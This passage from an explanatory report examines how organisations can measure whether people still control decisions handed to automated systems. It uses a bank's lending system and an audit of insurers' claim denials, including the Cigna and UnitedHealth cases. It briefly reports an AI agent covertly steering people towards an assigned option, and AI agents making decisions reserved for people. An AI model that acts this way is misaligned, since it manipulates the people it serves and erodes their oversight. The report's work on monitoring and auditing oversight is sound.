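The exception-routing rule determines which files people see, so the bank should track the share of files that reaches a person and record who last changed the rule. A falling share can mean that the system is taking over decisions, but it can also be harmless. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 per cent and the other 29.6 per cent. A bank that changed vendors might therefore send fewer files to people without letting more errors through.

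Before an organisation stops reviewing a kind of file, it should audit a sample of those files. *Counting the Bandages* suggests about 3/q audits without an error, where q is the highest error rate acceptable without review. If the true error rate were q, the chance of n audits all being clean would be (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. With q at 1 per cent and n at 300, that chance is about 5 per cent, so 300 clean files are fairly good evidence that the error rate is lower. The engineer who lowered the bank's threshold to clear a backlog had no such evidence. Reviewers would have changed a quarter of the decisions that stopped reaching them, so an audit would probably have found an error within the first ten files.

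### Where executives' options come from

Senior people make fewer decisions, and each one is harder to score as right or wrong. For these it is more practical to record how the decision came about. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a short survey for high-stakes decisions at AI companies, which could accompany the usual sign-off. People would tick whether AI

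- generated the initial options they chose from
- provided analysis that informed the decision
- drafted the memo
- made a recommendation they adopted without significant changes
- flagged a risk that changed the decision.

The bank could attach the same questions to its board papers. Ticks beside both the first and fourth are the most worrying combination, because people then supplied neither the options nor the choice. A tick beside "drafted the memo" is less worrying, since it may only mean that somebody dislikes writing memos. Chan and colleagues warn that people may understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so the bank should check a few answers against the drafts.

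Pistillo and colleagues also suggest planting flawed proposals among those that go to senior staff and counting how many they override. To support this, they cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. How worrying that is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. A bank whose executives make ten major decisions a year couldn't plant enough flawed proposals to calculate a useful rate, though even one that was approved would be worth discussing.

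### Who can change the goals

To find out who controls the system's goals, the bank can list every account that can change its targets, thresholds or model version, and when each last did so. Chan and colleagues propose a similar list of what AI may do with and without human approval. Ghanem names several changes that only people should make, including changing the requirements or the limits on what a system may do alone, replacing a model and switching off a control.

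A target that nobody has changed for three years may still be the right one. It is more worrying if the head of lending doesn't know how to change the target, or if the log shows changes she never heard about. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report every case where an AI agent made a decision reserved for people, and a bank's board could ask for the same report.

The board should also ask how much the system can commit without approval. For AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring how much computing power agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion. The equivalent at the bank is the total credit its system can extend or withdraw before a person has to agree.

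### Can staff run the process without the system?

The bank can test how well its staff work without the system by switching it off for a morning and giving them 20 renewals. It should record how many they finish, how many of their limits a second expert would accept, and which information they couldn't find. In a separate drill, the bank can time how long it takes to stop the system from changing any more limits.

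It isn't a warning sign that staff are slower than the system, because nobody expects three people to keep up with software. Not every lost skill matters, either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but is no less empowered, because they have GPS. The bank's staff don't need to be able to copy figures quickly, but they do need to be able to tell whether a limit is reasonable, because otherwise they can't judge the system's work.

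It is hard to say how often to repeat the drill, because estimates of how fast ability declines are far apart. Sahoo's simulation of failing institutions assumes that they lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, and another 9 per cent through disuse. But these rates are based partly on research that, by Sahoo's account, found skill losses of 10 to 15 per cent a month among people who rely on AI. The bank would do better to test its own staff every quarter at first and see how fast their results change.

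### How people game the signals

Once a reviewer's bonus depends on one of these numbers, she has a reason to improve the number without improving the review.

Reviewers who expect planted errors learn what they look like. If every test file has a newly created customer number, the team will notice within a month and then catch all the planted errors while missing real ones. The tester can make this harder by varying the errors and planting them at random times throughout the year. Ghanem's ratio also helps detect the problem. If reviewers catch more and more of the planted errors but no more of the system's own, they have probably learned to recognise the test.

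Minimum times are even easier to defeat. If the "approve" button stays grey for 60 seconds, people will open a file, answer an email and come back. Approvals will then cluster in the log at 61 or 62 seconds. Recording times without enforcing a minimum gives more accurate data, and giving each reviewer fewer files does more to encourage reading than a timer.

A quota for overrides does direct harm. Suppose the bank requires the head of lending to reject at least 12 of her 400 weekly renewals (3 per cent), and the system gets four wrong (1 per cent). Even if she catches all four, she has to reject eight good renewals to meet the quota. She has to reject even more good ones if the system improves. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading the cases behind it.

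Managers can game the signals too. A department that chooses its own planted errors will tend to choose obvious ones, and a department that wants a higher override rate can send reviewers only the files the system is least certain about. The internal auditor should therefore run the tests and report to the board. The bank should use the results mainly to decide how much to rely on an approval step, rather than to judge reviewers, because a reviewer who catches 10 per cent of errors in 45 seconds per file may be doing as well as anyone could.

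### Early signals, late signals and what to do

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn that small losses of human control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. They suggest looking for these losses with methods like those used for time series or longitudinal studies. The bank would therefore need to measure each signal before automating a task, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a catch rate of 50 per cent was a fall from 80 or a rise from 30.

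Some signals are likely to change when people have stopped doing the work but still could, while others change only after people have lost the ability or the means to take it back. The order in the table is a judgement based on that difference, and the signals may change in a different order in a particular organisation.

| Signal | When it tends to appear | Response |
|---|---|---|
| All the options executives see come from the system | Early | Ask executives for their own options first |
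| Thresholds change without the responsible executive's knowledge | Early | Undo the change until she has predicted its effects and approved it |
| Fewer cases reach a person | Early | Audit the cases that no longer do |
| Approvals take less time than reading the file | Early | Give each reviewer fewer files, or stop counting the approval as a check |
| Catch rate falls | Middle | Add an independent check, and limit what the system can do until the rate recovers |
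| Blind judgements rarely survive a disagreement | Middle | Have another expert judge the disputed files without labels |
| Nobody in the organisation can change the goals | Late | Stop extending the system, and renegotiate with the vendor |
| Staff can't judge cases without the system | Late | Hire or retrain people before automating anything further |

Complaints and losses also tend to arrive late. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them. A month with few complaints or losses is therefore weak evidence that the bank's decisions are sound.

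Acting on the early signals costs little, so a bank can do it even if a few turn out to be false alarms. The late signals require expensive corrections, so it makes sense to repeat the test before acting, but not to wait a year to do so.

The bank can also reduce the system's influence without switching it off. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models the final decision as a weighted average:

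Decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

Here α is the weight the organisation gives the AI, not Aghion and Tirole's congruence. If the system proposes a limit of $20,000 and an analyst proposes $30,000, an α of 0.8 gives $22,000 and an α of 0.3 gives $27,000. In Dixon's model the organisation adjusts α as evidence about the system's reliability changes, and it doesn't treat the system's confidence as a reason for trust. In simulations this policy did better than simpler ones when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the quality was persistently poor, a simpler policy that moved straight back towards the reference worked best.

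All of this assumes a reference recommendation exists. The bank has dismissed the analysts who could have supplied one, so it can lower α only if it hires someone or finds an independent model. It should choose its fallback before it needs one.

### Measuring drift across an economy

Nobody has a measure like these for a whole society. Chin and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to humanity having no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives. They take control at that scale to mean people's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine their future. Researchers can't test that capacity by planting an error and checking whether people catch it.

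Kulveit and colleagues propose several partial measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. For politics, they suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They leave open what level of any of these measures would mean that human influence was critically compromised.

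Both corporate measures would count a signature as human control, even if the person signing had barely looked at the decision. A survey that asked who approves the bank's renewals would record 400 human decisions a week. Spending is easier to count because every payment leaves a record, but a payment that somebody approved in two seconds would count as supervised. A statistics office could at least publish a minimum for unsupervised spending by adding up the payments that no person approved. For major decisions, it might do better to ask a sample of firms the questions that Chan and colleagues propose.

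*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) examines theoretically how to measure the control a person loses by relying on an AI adviser. It requires a measure that separates control from luck, since someone who prospers whatever she does may have no control over the outcome. Similarly, rising incomes wouldn't show that people still controlled the economy.

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues published one of the few large measurements from real use, covering 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. An AI tool that protects users' privacy rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to hand over decisions and actions that depend on their values. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher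 in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the model, the users or the kind of person who gives feedback had changed. Users also rated the conversations with this potential more favorably than average, so satisfaction would be a misleading signal, as it is for managers who feel that software has improved their decisions.

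The study measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. It covered one company's product, and two of the four researchers work for that company. It looked at consumers, so it has little bearing on how businesses decide. For example, a head of lending who clicks "approve" 400 times a week has no conversation for such a tool to rate.

AI companies publish more about their own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people and software oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how the company carries out each kind of task, and had a separate Claude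 model rate how automated it was. By August, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the research, up from under 1 per cent in February, but did none of it fully autonomously.

"Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise and approve the result. This measures who does the work, and the person who approves it may have a lot of authority or very little. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at these companies still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions. Anthropic's research on its coding tool likewise finds that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that an average can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task.

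People see little of this activity. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and sends the roughly 50 with the highest priority to a person. If the software ranks them well, 50 may be enough. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of whether human reviewers of such transcripts catch what the software misses.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
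| Share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI | Proposed by Kulveit and colleagues |
| Unsupervised AI spending, and AI's share of GDP | Proposed by Kulveit and colleagues |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions at AI companies | Proposed by Chan and colleagues |
| Catch rate of people who review AI agents' work at AI companies | Proposed by Pistillo and colleagues |
| Disempowerment potential in consumer chats | Measured by Sharma and colleagues for one product |
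| Share of AI research that AI leads, and oversight of agents | Published by Anthropic about itself |
| Firms' use of algorithmic management | Surveyed by the OECD in six countries |

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor its figures. But a company can still keep much of the evidence private. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. As a result, readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

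## A worked audit of insurance claim decisions

Lawsuits and leaks have exposed a good deal about how US health insurers decide claims. An insurer can refuse to pay for treatment it considers medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor on its staff, usually called a medical director, to review the claim first. The medical director's signature on a denial is therefore supposed to mean that a doctor considered the case.

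### The list behind Cigna's denials

In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which lists tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna will cover each one. Software compares claims with the list, and former employees said that doctors signed denials for the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after receiving one of these denials for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial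 because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer eventually ruled in his favour.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to pay for routine screenings faster, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that nobody was refused care, because the reviews came after treatment. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. A congressional committee also asked Cigna for documents. According to ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans) appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80 per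 cent of those appeals.

Patients sued in California, arguing that their plans promised decisions by a medical director. Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions, because they used the system. The federal court rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that Cigna couldn't read the promise as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, and found that three of the six patients had never had an insurance claim go through PxDx.

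In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026 and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the schedule the parties proposed, arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would last until March 2027.

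If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors who signed had very little real authority over these denials, but the software didn't have much either. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna had hired to find savings, drew up the list with his team. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage. It estimated in an internal presentation that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year, save about $2.4 million and annoy customers, and it then added the test. The people who controlled the list knew roughly what the change would do when they made it, so a few executives and designers seem to have been in control.

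The doctors also lost no discretion over the nerve test, because Cigna had previously paid for it without anyone looking at the file. PxDx changed the default from paying to refusing, and a doctor's signature made each refusal look like a medical judgement.

Managers can also weaken a review without any software. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, said her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy. She had found mistakes in files prepared by nurses, such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. By Day's account, her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and told her to work faster. An auditor who found a low catch rate at such a company would need to ask how managers treat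 reviewers who catch many errors.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The software in the UnitedHealth case, nH Predict, is closer to a system that learns from data. It compares a patient with records of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*). Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, had about 19 days of rehabilitation before UnitedHealth stopped paying. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate and other patients allege that UnitedHealth used the prediction in place of doctors' judgement.

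Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, told Becker's that nH Predict isn't used to make coverage decisions (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). Optum describes the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need, and says that Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan determine coverage.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had told patients that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves open whether nH Predict determines coverage. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on what the tool was for, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company rewarded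 its care coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. It does not require UnitedHealth to hand over the source code or data. The case was still at the evidence stage in September 2026, when the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadline for the patients' experts to 14 October.

The documents on pay and performance may be more useful for judging control than the source code, which couldn't show whether a care coordinator felt free to ignore the prediction. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises reporting by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days. On a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, the prediction would effectively have been the decision. If it applied to an average over many patients, staff could have given one patient longer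 by giving another less. Either way, a machine would have produced the number and managers would have made it binding, so a full description of the decision would have to include both.

The best-known figure from the case is a "90 per cent error rate", which Potter traces to the complaint. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody rechecked the other 99,800, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 to almost 100 per cent. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90 per cent too high, but we can't tell by how much.

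The Minnesota court also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict. UnitedHealth adopted a new contractor, new procedures and a new model together, so the denial rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

State laws have mostly required a doctor's involvement. California already required a licensed physician, competent in the clinical issues involved, to make any denial based on medical necessity. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, also bars AI tools from making these denials. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for the doctor's review or a minimum share of errors that the doctor must catch.

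### An invented insurer, before and after

Outsiders can't yet measure how well Cigna's or UnitedHealth's doctors catch errors, so this example uses an invented insurer whose auditor can measure it. In year 3, the insurer's model "settles" a claim by paying it or by sending a proposed denial straight to a medical director.

| | Year 0 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Adjusters | 200 | 20 |
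| Claims an adjuster sees | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Claims the model settles | 0 | 180,000 |
| Denials signed by medical directors | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Directors' time on denials | 400 hours | 100 hours |
| Average time per denial | 120 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Planted errors caught | 120 of 200 | 16 of 200 |

A doctor signs every denial in both years, so a regulator who checked only for signatures would find full compliance. The 20 remaining adjusters each handle 1,000 claims a year, as before. But the share of claims denied has risen from 6 to 15 per cent. Even if the adjusters recommended denying all 20,000 claims they saw, at least 10,000 denials would have to come from the model. If they still recommend denying 6 per cent, 28,800 denials come from the model.

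In year 0, the director had only two minutes per denial, but an adjuster had already read the file and explained the recommendation, so she was checking the adjuster's reasoning. In year 3, most files reach her with only the model's recommendation, and she has a tenth of the time to review each one.

The auditor's planted errors are denials that two independent doctors agree are wrong. One refuses physiotherapy because the patient supposedly never had knee surgery, for instance, although the surgeon's report is in the file. The catch rate is 60 per cent in year 0 and 8 per cent in year 3. To allow for chance, the auditor can use the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when a rate is close to zero:

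(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval is 53 to 67 per cent for year 0 and 5 to 13 per cent for year 3. Combining the two gives a fall of 44 to 59 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

The auditor can therefore report that the directors' approval stopped few errors of this kind in year 3, probably between one in twenty and one in eight, down from more than half three years earlier. The insurer should no longer describe that approval as an effective safeguard against such errors.

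The test doesn't establish why the catch rate fell. Haste is the obvious explanation, but the planted errors were also rarer in year 3, at about one file in 150 compared with one in 60, which alone could lower the catch rate. The auditor could give the directors another 200 planted errors at the year 3 rate, with two minutes per file. If they caught about 60 per cent again, the insurer would know that lack of time was the problem. Fixing it would take 1,000 hours for 30,000 denials, at two minutes each.

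The catch rates also don't measure how many real denials are wrong. Estimating that requires a blind recheck of a random sample. Appeals are no substitute, for the same reason that the 90 per cent figure is so uninformative. Suppose the sample implies that 5 per cent of proposed denials were wrong in both year 0 and year 3. If directors reject only the wrong ones they catch, about 250 wrong denials got through in year 0 and about 1,390 in year 3.

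### Changing one fact at a time

The auditor knows that the adjusters have lost most of their discretion and that the directors' signatures don't replace it. To find out who, if anyone, now has it, she runs the model on 1,000 claims from year 0. The adjusters had denied 60 of them, and the model denies 150, so the rise comes from how the insurer judges claims, not from the claims themselves. The insurer had trained the model to spot claims like those it later regretted paying, but nobody chose a denial rate of 15 per cent. When the auditor alters a few details in 20 old files, neither the directors nor the developers can predict which ones the model will now deny.

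On those facts, the insurer has lost control of these decisions to a machine. Each other row in the table changes one fact but keeps the signatures, the 12 seconds and the 8 per cent catch rate the same.

| Fact changed | Who has real authority over denials | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| None | The machine | Fewer automatic denials until people can check them |
| Directors rewrite the denial rules each quarter, and outcomes follow | A few directors | Outside limits on the directors, and easier appeals |
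| The model errs less than the adjusters did | Still the machine | Regular independent checks of its accuracy |
| Only the vendor can change the denial threshold | The designer | A contract that gives the insurer that power |

Suppose the directors who rewrite the rules decide in spring to allow a second MRI scan within six months. They predict 900 fewer denials, and the claims records then show 870 fewer. The directors clearly control the policy, even though they barely look at individual cases. Two hundred adjusters used to share that control. Cigna's decision about the nerve test, as ProPublica describes it, looks much like this. The patients need someone besides the directors who can object to a rule, and someone who can make an exception when a case doesn't fit it.

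The more accurate model is harder to judge. Suppose 5 per cent of the adjusters' proposed denials were wrong but only 1 per cent of the model's are. About 280 wrong denials then get through in year 3, up from 250 in year 0, but the insurer denies two and a half times as many claims, so the share of signed denials that are wrong falls from 2.1 to 0.9 per cent. The model could be wrong about up to 2.2 per cent of its proposed denials before signed denials became less reliable than in year 0.

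An insurer might reasonably prefer this model to its old adjusters, but it has still lost control to a machine, because its directors would sign nearly anything the model proposed. If an update raised the model's error rate to 10 per cent, about 2,800 of 30,000 signed denials would be wrong, and the directors' review would prevent very few such errors.

The auditor should also ask what counted as an error. If nearly all 30,000 denials are correct, and the claims haven't changed, the adjusters must have been paying roughly 18,000 claims a year that the insurer could have refused. Some of those payments were presumably mistakes, but for others the adjusters may have used their discretion to give a patient the benefit of the doubt. A reviewer who marks every denial permitted by the rules as "correct" will give the model a high score without noticing that this leniency has disappeared.

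In the vendor's case, the model scores each claim and proposes a denial if the score is above a threshold. The log shows that the vendor lowered the threshold in March, expecting about 3,000 more denials a year, and that the insurer learned of it from a monthly report. The directors can resist only by rejecting denials one at a time, with 12 seconds for each, or by ending the contract. The auditor can test the vendor's power by having the insurer ask for the old threshold back and checking whether the vendor restores it, how long that takes and what it costs.

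Even then, the vendor may not control everything. If it can predict that denials will rise by 3,000 but not which patients will lose, it has chosen only the number of denials, and the machine determines which patients' claims are denied.
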